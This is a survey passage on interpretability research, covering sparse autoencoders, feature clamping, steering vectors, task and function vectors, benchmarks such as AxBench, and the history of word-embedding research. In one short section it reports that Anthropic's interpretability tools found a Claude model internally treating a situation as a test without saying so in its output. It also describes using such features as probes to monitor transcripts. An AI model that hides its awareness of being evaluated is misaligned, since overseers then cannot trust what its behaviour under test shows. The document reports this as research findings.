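| | Word vectors (Faruqui and colleagues) | Activations (Templeton and colleagues) |
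|---|---|---|
| Data | one vector per word | one vector per token in its context |
| Reconstruction error | $\lVert x-Da\rVert_2^2$ | $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2$ |
| Sparsity penalty | $\lambda\sum_i\lvert a_i\rvert$ | $\lambda\sum_i f_i\lVert d_i\rVert_2$ |
| Guard against long directions | separate term, $\tau\lVert D\rVert_2^2$ | the factor $\lVert d_i\rVert_2$ in the penalty |
| Weights | positive or negative | zero or positive |
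| How it finds the weights | solves a problem for each word | one learned step |

The two sparsity penalties are the same after rescaling. If we scale every direction to length 1 and let $a_i = f_i\lVert d_i\rVert_2$, the loss becomes $\lVert x-b-Da\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_i a_i$. This is the older objective with a constant vector $b$ added and no negative weights. Murphy and colleagues had already used the same restriction on weights with word statistics in 2012.

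Later variants of the sparse autoencoder also have counterparts in the older sparse coding. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) describes the top-*k* autoencoder, which keeps the *k* largest strengths and sets the others to zero. Arora and colleagues had already put the same kind of limit on the number of atoms per word.

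The real mathematical difference is the encoder, which SPINE already had in 2017. The encoder saves a lot of computation, because finding the best weights separately for billions of activations would be very slow. But it also restricts which weights the method can find. With the earlier dictionary of (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (0.71, 0.71), sparse coding can rebuild (1, 1) from the diagonal alone, and any positive multiple of (1, 0) or (0, 1) from that direction alone. For an encoder to do the same, its diagonal unit must output 1.41 for (1, 1) and 0 for all those multiples, however large. A unit of the form ReLU(*e*·*x* + *b*) can output 0 for all of them only if *b* and both entries of *e* are zero or negative, and then it also outputs 0 for (1, 1). So the autoencoder must either make some errors or learn a different dictionary.

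Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, prefer to see a sparse autoencoder as a set of linear probes whose labels nobody knows yet. Each encoder row is a detector, and each decoder direction is what the unit adds to the reconstruction. They treat the decoder direction as the feature, rather than the encoder row, because a good detector may also include weights that cancel unrelated signals.

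### From BERT to Claude

The first of these studies, *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun et al., 2021), extended the claim about word vectors to BERT, proposing that each contextual representation is a sparse sum of "transformer factors". Yun and colleagues used sparse coding with no negative weights, which did not need an encoder, to learn a single dictionary for the outputs of all the layers. To interpret a factor, they read the passages that activated it most strongly and used LIME, a method that estimates how much each word in a passage contributes. This was mostly the same kind of evidence that word-vector researchers had used, with passages in place of lists of words.

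Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic moved to sparse autoencoders in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They studied a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, and their main dictionary had 4,096 features, including some for Arabic script and DNA sequences. A human rater scored each feature and neuron from 0 to 14, based on how confidently and consistently the rater could interpret it. The median feature scored 12. The median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater could not even form a hypothesis about it.

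Cunningham and colleagues studied small open models from the Pythia family at about the same time, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (published 2024). They had a language model describe each feature, then measured how well the description predicted the feature's activations. Their features scored higher than neurons and directions from principal component analysis and ICA. They also edited features while a Pythia model worked out who receives an object in a sentence, and located the cause of its answers more precisely than earlier decompositions allowed.

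Templeton and colleagues then asked whether the method would work on a commercial model. They took activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet and trained three autoencoders:

| Features | Never active in 10 million tokens | Remaining features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 11.7 million |

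In each of the three autoencoders, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. Even in the smallest autoencoder, a feature was active on less than 0.03% of tokens on average, which is much sparser than SPINE, whose units were active for about 15% of the vocabulary. But the autoencoders missed up to 35% of the variation, and the missing part could be important.

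One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and to photographs of it, though the autoencoder had learned only from text. In several languages, it was the most active feature on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge. To check how well such labels fit, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activating passages per feature from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Passages that activated a feature strongly matched its label well, but those that activated it weakly matched less well. For the bridge feature, the weaker matches included passages about other San Francisco landmarks.

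They found it much harder to measure the opposite failure, in which a feature stays inactive on text that fits its label. Naming a word-vector dimension after its top words similarly doesn't show whether other words that fit the name score low on it.

### What word-vector researchers could not test

A table of static embeddings has one vector per word, so *right* has the same vector in a street direction and in a computer program, and features that depend on context can't be found there. One of Claude's features, for example, was active on the misspelling *rihgt* when it appeared as a variable name in Python, C or Scheme, but not when it appeared in an English sentence about turning right. The same feature was active on division by zero and other programming mistakes. Another feature was active on functions that add numbers, including functions that add only by calling another function that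 does.

Automatic labelling is also new. In the word intrusion test, people saw four or five top words from each dimension in a sample. A language model can process thousands of passages, including ones with weak activations, so millions of features can be scored. Templeton and colleagues used this method to compare 100 random features with 100 random neurons, and found the features significantly easier to interpret. For 82% of the features they checked, no neuron in the preceding layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so most of these features did not simply duplicate a neuron.

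The strongest new evidence comes from changing a feature and reading what the model writes. Zhang and colleagues had added a "female" factor to *king* in 2019 and arrived near *queen*, but that tested only where a vector lay. Templeton and colleagues "clamped" features, which means fixing a feature's strength at a chosen value α while Claude runs. As Jørgensen and Hansen set out the procedure, the program first records the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. It changes the strength of feature *j*, decodes the result and adds the missing part back. Everything except the change then cancels:

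$$x_{new}=x+(\alpha-f_j)\,d_j.$$

Clamping is therefore vector addition, with an amount that depends on how active the feature already was.

When Templeton and colleagues clamped the bridge feature to ten times its highest natural value, Claude wrote that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. When they turned the error feature up, Claude produced an error message for correct code. When they turned it far down and gave Claude faulty code, Claude produced the output the code would have had without the fault. They also clamped the addition feature while Claude read a function that multiplies 1 by 2, and Claude answered 3 and wrote that the function returns a sum.

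These tests show that the directions affect the output in ways that fit their labels. They are weaker evidence about how the model normally works, because it never reaches ten times the highest natural value by itself. The addition feature has better support, because Templeton and colleagues also found it among the ten features with the strongest estimated contributions when Claude ran code that involved an addition function.

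### Old objections return

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights would learn the same features. Only about 30% of the features in a 131,000-feature autoencoder trained on part of Llama 3 8B also appeared in another run. Xia and Zhu had criticized SPINE for the same inconsistency.

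Xia and Zhu's explanation, which blamed the absolute-value penalty, doesn't fit the newer results well. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders with this penalty were more stable than top-*k* ones. They concluded that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations, but that researchers should not treat them as a complete list of what the model uses. Accepting this conclusion means giving up the stronger hope that there is one correct dictionary to find.

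The number of features also affects what each one means. Muchane and colleagues describe "feature splitting", in which a larger autoencoder replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones, such as breeds in place of *dog*. SPINE had a similar problem: adding dimensions made its vectors easier to read but less useful. Arora and colleagues had noted that sparse coding becomes ordinary clustering when each word uses only one atom. Clustering requires choosing how finely to divide the data, and there may be no single right choice.

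Muchane and colleagues address this by learning both levels. Each broad feature gets its own small autoencoder, which runs only when the broad feature is active. For example, one broad feature covered marriage, with narrower ones for engagement and divorce. On a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B, this version reconstructed the data better than a standard top-*k* autoencoder and was at least as easy to interpret. The method assumes that concepts form a hierarchy with a particular geometry. The LessWrong post on feature geometry disputes this claim about categorical concepts.

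In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on transformers of the same design with random weights. The automatic labels for the autoencoders' features scored about equally well on both. A random transformer has learned nothing about language, so a high score cannot by itself show that a feature reflects something the model learned.

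Zhang and Bowman were similarly surprised when they probed a random network for parts of speech, and the explanation is probably similar too. Even a random network passes along information about which word it was given, and a feature that is active on a single word is easy to describe. Features such as the one for programming errors are much harder to explain this way, and clamping gives further evidence that a trained model uses them. But researchers have clamping evidence only for features they have tested individually, and automatic scores are attractive because nobody can test millions of features by hand.

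In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders help in practice by training classifiers on language model activations for 113 datasets, including under difficult conditions such as few examples or wrong labels. Some classifiers built on sparse features beat ordinary ones on individual datasets. But adding the sparse-feature classifiers to a set of ordinary methods, and choosing the best method for each dataset, gave no consistent improvement.

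In this respect sparse features did worse on language models than on word vectors, where Faruqui and colleagues had improved most test scores. Some of that improvement may have come just from making the vectors longer. A language model's activations already have thousands of dimensions, so adding more probably helps a linear classifier less.

Results like these changed the priorities of Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research there, said in a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team had spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In March 2025, the team announced that it was giving them lower priority, as AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts.

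### Better labels, or a different job

Jørgensen and Hansen respond to one of the negative results, which came from a 2025 benchmark called AxBench. Wu and colleagues had used it to test whether clamping a feature makes a model write about a chosen concept, and concluded that even simple methods did better. Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that the problem lay in the feature labels, which language models had written. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". They used each feature as a probe, marking a post if the feature was active on more than a certain share of its tokens, and looked for the tag that best matched the marked posts.

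With the new labels, features in Gemma 2 performed nearly as well as LoRA, which trains a small addition to the model's weights, but still worse than asking for the topic in the prompt. The comparison somewhat favours the features, because Jørgensen and Hansen selected those with a strong effect on the output, kept at most the 50 best matches, and chose a separate strength for each. Wu and colleagues had used one strength for all features. The result shows that some features can control the output well, but it doesn't show that a typical feature can.

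Another defence is that sparse autoencoders should do a different job, as Peng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. A probe needs labelled examples, so it can only find a property that someone has already thought of. Losing to probes on known concepts does not count against a tool for suggesting new ones, but researchers then need another way to judge whether the suggestions are good.

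### Were the neurons readable all along?

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged the reason for using learned dictionaries. Researchers had turned to them because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, which superposition could explain. The standard example was a neuron in an image model that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that this neuron detects a V shape. A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these had one main function, 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

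A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but it studied a different model, GPT-2 XL. *I Can See Everything*, a commentary on the essay, warns against reading this as a jump from 1.7% to 90%. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a fairer comparison by reporting that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly sampled GPT-2 XL neurons.

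Much depends on what counts as one meaning. One neuron was first active on the letters *iy*, then on *diy* and finally on *do it yourself*. Cammarata calls this generalisation along a chain of related cases, but a stricter judge might count several meanings. Nanda thinks the definition is too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. People who name word-vector dimensions face the same temptation to define a meaning loosely, because a broad enough theme can cover almost any list of words.

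Two studies from November 2026 test neurons by their effects, which is less open to this criticism. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the main feedforward layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron was active from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues concede that some neurons have several unrelated meanings. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds *John* for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, but a text rarely concerns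 both.

None of this could make the axes of a word2vec vector interpretable. Those axes are arbitrary, whereas a neuron's axis matters because the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) counterclockwise by 45 degrees, then apply ReLU and rotate back, we get (1, −1), so the rotation has changed what the network computes.

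Superposition would remain even if neurons were readable. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which all add their outputs to a running vector with 1,600 dimensions, so their output directions must overlap. If only a few neurons matter at a time, as Tigges and colleagues found in Qwen, the network already contains something like a sparse code, with its neurons' output directions as the dictionary. The disagreement is then about whether a second, learned dictionary describes the running vector any better.

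### Sparse autoencoders in late 2026

The large laboratories have mostly stopped trying to decompose whole models, but have kept the tools they built for it. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, described how the Google DeepMind team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it can measure progress. Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of networks through their interpretable components, and now favours work likely to improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text reveals less.

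Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe how Anthropic still uses sparse autoencoders to find features behind worrying behaviour in a transcript, such as signs of distress or of recognising a test. Anthropic then uses those features as probes on other transcripts. But an autoencoder that works token by token can produce thousands to millions of activations even for a short conversation, and many concern only syntax or particular words.

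Der and colleagues therefore averaged the activations over each conversation turn and trained an autoencoder on the averages. In one test, a model answered that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it is 95, when the correct answer is 88. The ordinary autoencoder's most active features were about digits and arithmetic, while the top feature of the averaged version was about wrong answers to number puzzles. A judge model preferred the averaged features as a description of a turn 77% of the time. However, the averaged features were worse for picking out the right turn from ten, with 74% accuracy against 95% for the ordinary features, because averaging removes particular words. This partly reverses the step from word vectors to activations in context, since a single vector again summarises many tokens.

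Anthropic has also replaced the sparse list with ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The aim is still accurate reconstruction through a narrow channel, but the channel is now text, which people can read without first naming any features. The researchers used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and it revealed cases in which the model internally represented a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. Training rewards only reconstruction, so a fluent description may be wrong, and the researchers checked their main findings with other methods.

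## Does steering a language model descend from word arithmetic?

A steering vector is any vector added to a model's activations to change its output. Clamping a feature adds a multiple of a direction found by a sparse autoencoder, but researchers can also get a direction by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for another, much as *woman* minus *man* gives a direction for gender. This method closely follows the one for word analogies, and some of the researchers who developed this kind of steering name word vectors as a forerunner. Steering and word analogies are quite different, though, in what happens after the addition.

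### Love minus hate

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, start with two prompts that differ in one property, such as "Love" and "Hate". Their program pads the shorter prompt until both have the same number of tokens, runs the model on each, and records the activations entering one chosen layer. The difference between the two recordings is the steering vector. When the model later processes a user's prompt, the program adds a multiple of this vector at the same layer, starting at the first token:

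$$h' = h + c\,(h_{love}-h_{hate}).$$

The remaining layers then process the changed activations, and the model continues the text. Its weights stay the same.

| Step | Word analogy | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a contrast | *woman* and *man* | "Love" and "Hate" |
| Subtract | two stored word vectors | activations at one layer |
| Scale | no scaling | multiply by a strength *c* |
| Add to | the vector for *king* | the activations for the user's prompt |
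| Get the answer | find the nearest word, usually excluding the question words | run the remaining layers |

The strength has no counterpart in the word analogy, and it greatly affects the result. In an invented model with two coordinates, "Love" is (4, 1) and "Hate" is (−2, 1), so their difference is (6, 0). If the user's prompt has an activation of (−3, 2), adding the difference at a strength of 0.2 moves it to (−1.8, 2), still on the negative side, while a strength of 1 moves it to (3, 2). A strength of 5 moves it to (27, 2), far outside the range that ordinary text produces, and the later layers may produce nonsense.

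Turner and colleagues chose the layer and the strength by trial and error, usually searching layers 6 to 24 and strengths from 3 to 20. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses a more careful procedure: it chooses the layer on separate data, picks a strength that keeps the model's loss of ability within a limit, and fixes both before the final test.

With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector, a model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." This was the most compelling of three attempts, so it is weak evidence of how reliably the method works. To measure the effect, Turner and colleagues had models continue 1,000 film reviews with the opposite sentiment. Llama 3 turned negative reviews positive 66.9% of the time with steering and 41.7% without it. For OPT, an older model, steering raised the figure from 44.5% to 56.4% but made the text clearly less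 fluent.

Another test used a vector for the topic of weddings, added at different layers of GPT-2 XL. It worked best at layer 6, where more than 90% of the outputs contained words related to weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. The vector had some effect even at the first layer. Activations there are still close to the model's stored token vectors, so steering there is nearly the same operation as adding a word offset.

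### Reading a table and changing a computation

A correct answer to a word analogy is evidence only about how training arranged the stored vectors. In steering, researchers change a computation and observe the result. If adding a direction makes the model write about weddings, the later layers must respond to that direction. Turner and colleagues therefore regard steering as stronger evidence than a probe, though they limit the conclusion to the contexts they examined. As with clamped features, a large enough change may produce behaviour that ordinary text never would.

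### Arithmetic on faces

Turner and colleagues name the word2vec analogies and earlier work on image models as forerunners. They credit Larsen and colleagues and White, both in 2016, with shifting an image model's activations along a direction for smiling. The term "steering vector" comes from Subramani and colleagues, who searched for such vectors in 2022 by gradually adjusting them instead of subtracting prompts.

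Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) tried word-vector arithmetic on images in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*. They trained one network, the generator, to turn a list of 100 random numbers into a picture, while a second network learned to tell the generator's pictures from real ones. They cited the *king* and *queen* example and did the same arithmetic on the lists that produced pictures of faces. The results were unstable when they used one picture for each concept, but consistent when they averaged the lists for three pictures.

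They also made a "turn" vector from averaged lists for faces looking left and right. Adding fractions of it to random lists turned the generated faces. Doing the arithmetic directly on the pixels instead gave a noisy overlap because the faces did not line up.

This work is closer to steering than the original word analogies were, because the generator has to compute a picture from the new list rather than search a fixed set of answers. However, Radford and colleagues presented pictures as evidence and did not report how often the arithmetic worked.

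### Subtracting whole models

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, moved the subtraction from activations to weights. They fine-tuned a model, which means training it further on a particular task, and subtracted its original weights from the new ones. They called the difference a task vector:

$$\tau=\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}-\theta_{\text{original}},\qquad \theta_{new}=\theta_{\text{original}}+\lambda\tau.$$

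Here θ stands for all the model's weights, and the strength λ is chosen on separate data. Unlike a steering vector, a task vector changes the model's weights, so it affects how the model processes every input.

Subtracting a task vector can reduce a behaviour. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and then subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Subtracting a random vector of the same size left the share at 4.8%, so the reduction depended on the vector's direction.

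Addition also worked, within limits. Ilharco and colleagues made task vectors from CLIP for eight image-classification tasks. Adding two of them produced a single model that kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialised models. With all eight vectors available, the best combined model kept 91.2%, whereas a model trained on all eight tasks together kept 99.4%. Most of the vectors were nearly at right angles to each other, which may be why they interfered so little. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) argues that addition requires "weight disentanglement", meaning that the directions for different tasks can be changed independently.

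Ilharco and colleagues repeated the *king* and *queen* analogy with photographs. They fine-tuned separate CLIP models on pictures of queens, men and women, and combined the vectors as queen + man − woman. Three versions of CLIP then recognised 30%, 94% and 100% of the pictures of kings, compared with none before the edit. But every category had the same placeholder name, "something", during training, so a model trained only on queens might already label kings correctly. They compared their result only with the original models, so the test lacks the kind of baseline that Linzen used for word analogies.

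Another of their analogies has such a baseline. To classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative without labelled Yelp examples, they took the task vector for classifying Amazon reviews, added one for Yelp's text and subtracted one for Amazon's. They also did the reverse. Across both directions and three model sizes, the arithmetic improved accuracy by 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points over training on the other site's reviews alone.

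Saphra and Wiegreffe write that word analogies left "clear marks" on both task vectors and steering vectors. Both clearly resemble word analogies, but researchers don't always acknowledge the connection. Ilharco and colleagues cite no paper on word vectors, even when they use kings and queens as an example, and say they were inspired by research on averaging the weights of trained models.

### A vector for "give the antonym"

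A language model can work out a task from examples in its prompt. Given several pairs such as *hot : cold*, it will often complete *big* with *small*. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for where the model represents the task itself by examining attention heads, the units within each layer that move information between tokens.

The researchers first recorded each attention head's average output at the last token of many prompts for the same task. Then they scrambled the answers in the examples so that the prompts no longer showed what the task was. On these scrambled prompts, they replaced one head's output at a time with its recorded average and measured how much more likely the right answer became. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the most influential heads (ten in GPT-J).

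Todd and colleagues added this vector at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the model. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions the model could answer when given ten examples.

A function vector for antonyms can't be a word offset. If adding *v* turned *big* into *small* and *small* into *big*, adding it twice would lead back to *big*, so *v* would have to be zero. Yet GPT-J gave the right answer 48.2% of the time when the antonym vector was added. The vector apparently causes later layers to find the antonym. Function vectors also work best in early and middle layers and have almost no effect near the end, while the offsets Merullo and colleagues found in GPT-2 work in late layers.

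Todd and colleagues then tested whether function vectors form parallelograms of their own. For a list of countries, they built a vector for "give the capital of the last country" from three simpler ones:

$$v_{\text{last, capital}}=v_{\text{first, capital}}+v_{\text{last, copy}}-v_{\text{first, copy}}.$$

They did the same for seven other tasks. These are some of the results for GPT-J:

| Task, applied to the last word in a list | Ten examples in the prompt | Vector from examples | Vector from addition |
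|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Product to company | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| Present to past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| English to French | 45% | 16% | 6% |
| Word to antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |

The vector made by addition did better than a prompt with ten examples on three of the eight tasks, but it did badly on some others. Todd and colleagues suggest that addition works when the model chooses a word and transforms it in separate operations. That doesn't explain why addition fails on the French task but works on the capitals task.

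Hendel and colleagues (2023) also use the term "task vector", but for something taken from a prompt's examples rather than a difference between weights. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) explains that their version is a vector in the activations, like a function vector.

### Averages that hide reversals

Early studies of steering mostly reported average effects. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked at the effects on individual inputs. They used a common version of the method, which averages the differences in the model's activations over many pairs of contrasting answers, much as Bolukbasi and colleagues had combined several word pairs to find a gender direction. They tested it on Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B with multiple-choice questions from 40 datasets, most of them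 about a particular trait or opinion.

For each question, the researchers varied the steering strength from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how steeply the model's preference for the intended answer rose. In several datasets, increasing the strength lowered that preference for almost half of the questions. The effect also depended on whether the intended answer was labelled A or B, although the researchers had balanced the labels when making the vectors. Datasets that were hard to steer in one model tended to be hard to steer in the other.

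*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering works better when the individual activation differences point in similar directions, measured by their average cosine with the steering vector. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar had measured much the same thing in word2vec using the cosines between offsets from the same relation. In both cases, averaging produces a vector even if the examples barely agree. The 2026 paper also found that steering works better when the activations for the two kinds of answer form clearly separate groups.

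### Steering against prompting

People can also change a model's output by prompting it. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts, using two sizes of Gemma 2. Another language model gave each response three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any score is zero. The researchers chose each steering method's strength on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

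They also tested how well most of the methods could detect a concept in text. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a passage with the concept above one without it.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT, the best fine-tuning method | 0.741 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both jobs | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
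| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

The difference between averages, the method closest to word arithmetic, was among the best at detecting concepts, but when used to steer it scored barely a quarter as high as prompting. The gap between detection and steering was even wider for the probe. A direction that detects a concept very well can therefore be poor at making a model produce it.

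Turner and colleagues had found the opposite for OPT, where prompting did worse than steering. But unlike the Gemma models, OPT had not been trained to follow instructions. Prompting also worked considerably better on the larger Gemma model than on the smaller one, while steering with the difference between averages did not.

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises AxBench for taking its concepts from descriptions of sparse autoencoder features instead of defining behaviours. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these labels often concern particular tokens and miss more abstract ideas. AxBench's ranking may also reflect how simple the steering methods were. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports that a prompt changes different tokens by different amounts, which popular steering methods don't reproduce. The paper's method estimates a separate steering strength for each token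 and compares favourably with prompting on AxBench, though prompting is still better for complex instructions.

Steering can also have side effects, and *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) notes that AxBench checks for them only through fluency and instruction following. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), prompting the smallest model for a concept cut its accuracy on maths problems from 79% to 61%, and no steering method did better. Combining vectors is also difficult, and *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) describes choosing strengths for four at once as a complex optimisation problem.

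*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) tested whether steering vectors are specific to their targets. It made vectors for pairs of competing ethical frameworks and scored every response on both frameworks in the pair. A specific vector should raise its own framework's score relative to the other's. In OLMo and Qwen, both vectors in a pair moved the two scores in the same direction or left them unchanged, and this held on two further sets of situations. Llama showed the same pattern on one set and almost no change on the other. Prompting favoured the requested framework in all three models. A test that scored only the intended framework could have counted some of these vectors as successes.

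## How did embedding research grow, and did later interpretability researchers use it?

Later interpretability research is connected to word embeddings through its citations, the techniques it adopted, and the researchers who worked on both word embeddings and language models, though each connection is uneven. These are better evidence of influence than the resemblance between steering a language model and word arithmetic, because similar methods can develop independently.

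### Why word2vec spread

Some methods for interpreting word vectors existed before word2vec made them popular. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that researchers introduced several of them between 2005 and 2012, using latent semantic analysis and other compressed tables of counts.

*10 Years of word2vec*, a blog post from about a decade later, describes the 2013 papers as a reset of the literature, after which people cited those papers and neglected the work behind them. One of the papers had more than 37,000 citations on Google Scholar, while an important source for it had 1,216. The post attributes this to word2vec's vectors both capturing regularities of language, such as analogies, and improving practical programs. Later designs that tried to represent more of a word's meaning rarely did both. Some gave each word a region instead of a point, so that the region for *dog* could lie inside the region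 for *mammal*, but these had not been adopted in practical systems.

Studying word vectors also required few resources. For the word equations, Templeton used ready-made fastText vectors and Gensim, a free software library that already included the analogy test. Rewriting 30,000 words took a few hours on 32 ordinary processors, with no graphics chips. The study grew out of a thesis at Williams College.

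*Tracing the Evolution of Word Embedding Techniques in Natural Language Processing* (Nguyen, Sai and Nguyen, 2026) describes how researchers extended the idea beyond single words. Doc2Vec (2014) learned a vector for each document. Skip-Thought (2015) applied the skip-gram task to sentences, using each one to predict the sentences before and after it. Poincaré embeddings (2017) placed categories such as *animal*, *mammal* and *dog* in a curved space with much more room near its edge, so a few general terms fit near the centre and many specific ones around them. In other disciplines, sociologists used word vectors to study class, medical researchers trained vectors for medical concepts, and political scientists compared word2vec and GloVe settings for their own texts.

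Sense2Vec (2015) labelled each word with its part of speech before training, so that *duck* the bird and *duck* the verb had separate vectors instead of sharing one. The labels could not separate two noun senses of a word, such as a river *bank* and a savings *bank*. ELMo (2018) and BERT, released within a year of it, replaced static vectors with contextual representations. ELMo processed the sentence in both directions, and BERT was trained to predict hidden words from the words on either side.

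Contextual models soon dominated the field, and a table of static vectors became the first step inside a larger network. At first, though, an average of GloVe vectors was sometimes better for judging the similarity of sentences than BERT's vector for a whole sentence. Sentence-BERT (2019) fixed this by training BERT specifically to compare sentences.

### What 149 papers can show

Nguyen and colleagues also tried to measure this change. They collected 149 papers, published between 1954 and 2025, that introduced or improved a method for making embeddings. Only 18 of them appeared before 2013. Another 77 appeared from 2013 to 2019, and 54 from 2020 to 2025, with a peak in 2020 and a sharp fall afterwards. The kinds of method changed as well:

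| Kind of method | Up to 2019 (95 papers) | 2020 to 2025 (54 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Counts and other statistics | 20.0% | 1.9% |
| Static word vectors | 42.1% | 18.5% |
| Contextual representations | 20.0% | 48.1% |
| Vectors for sentences or documents | 17.9% | 31.5% |

Nguyen and colleagues attribute much of the change to GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI released in mid-2020. The timing fits ELMo and BERT better. The second group includes every paper from 2020, the peak year, and researchers must have written some of those before GPT-3 came out. They also report a fall from 11 papers a year to 9, but 11 is the average for 2013 to 2019 only. The average for 1954 to 2019 is below two.

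The collection is small and hand-picked. Nguyen and colleagues found papers partly by asking ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for suggestions, which they checked on Google Scholar, and partly by following citations. One person classified all the papers. The large shift from static to contextual methods is probably real, but differences of a few papers from one year to the next mean little.

The study counts only papers that propose a method. Linzen's tests of analogies and Gonen and Goldberg's tests of debiased vectors would not qualify, so the count does not measure research on interpreting embeddings. That research continued after the peak. In 2025, when few people were still proposing new static vectors, Karkada and colleagues published their account of what word2vec learns. Because the study leaves out such work, the claim that 54 older techniques "received no further attention" after 2019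 applies only to the papers it collected.

Company researchers contributed to 36% of the papers up to 2019 and 50% of the later ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Their share fell within each type of research (static, contextual and sentence-level), but their overall share rose because the field moved toward contextual models. These models need far more computing power, and companies had done most of the work on them from the start. Research on static vectors remained mostly academic.

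### Two groups of researchers

Saphra and Wiegreffe describe two communities that study how language models work internally. The older one is part of natural language processing, the field that builds programs to handle human language. Its members were publishing studies of grammar in recurrent networks by 2016. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and the field's main conference added an interpretability track in 2020.

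Several members of this community had worked on word vectors. Omer Levy, who proved the link between word2vec and PMI with Yoav Goldberg, and Christopher Manning, who co-invented GloVe, helped write a 2019 study of BERT's attention. Goldberg also worked on a 2021 method that removes a property from a model's representations to see how the model's behaviour changes. Tal Linzen published a study of grammar in recurrent networks in 2016, the same year as his paper on word analogies. Many of the people who analysed single-word vectors went on to study language models, although Saphra and Wiegreffe call the enthusiasm for analysing those vectors short-lived.

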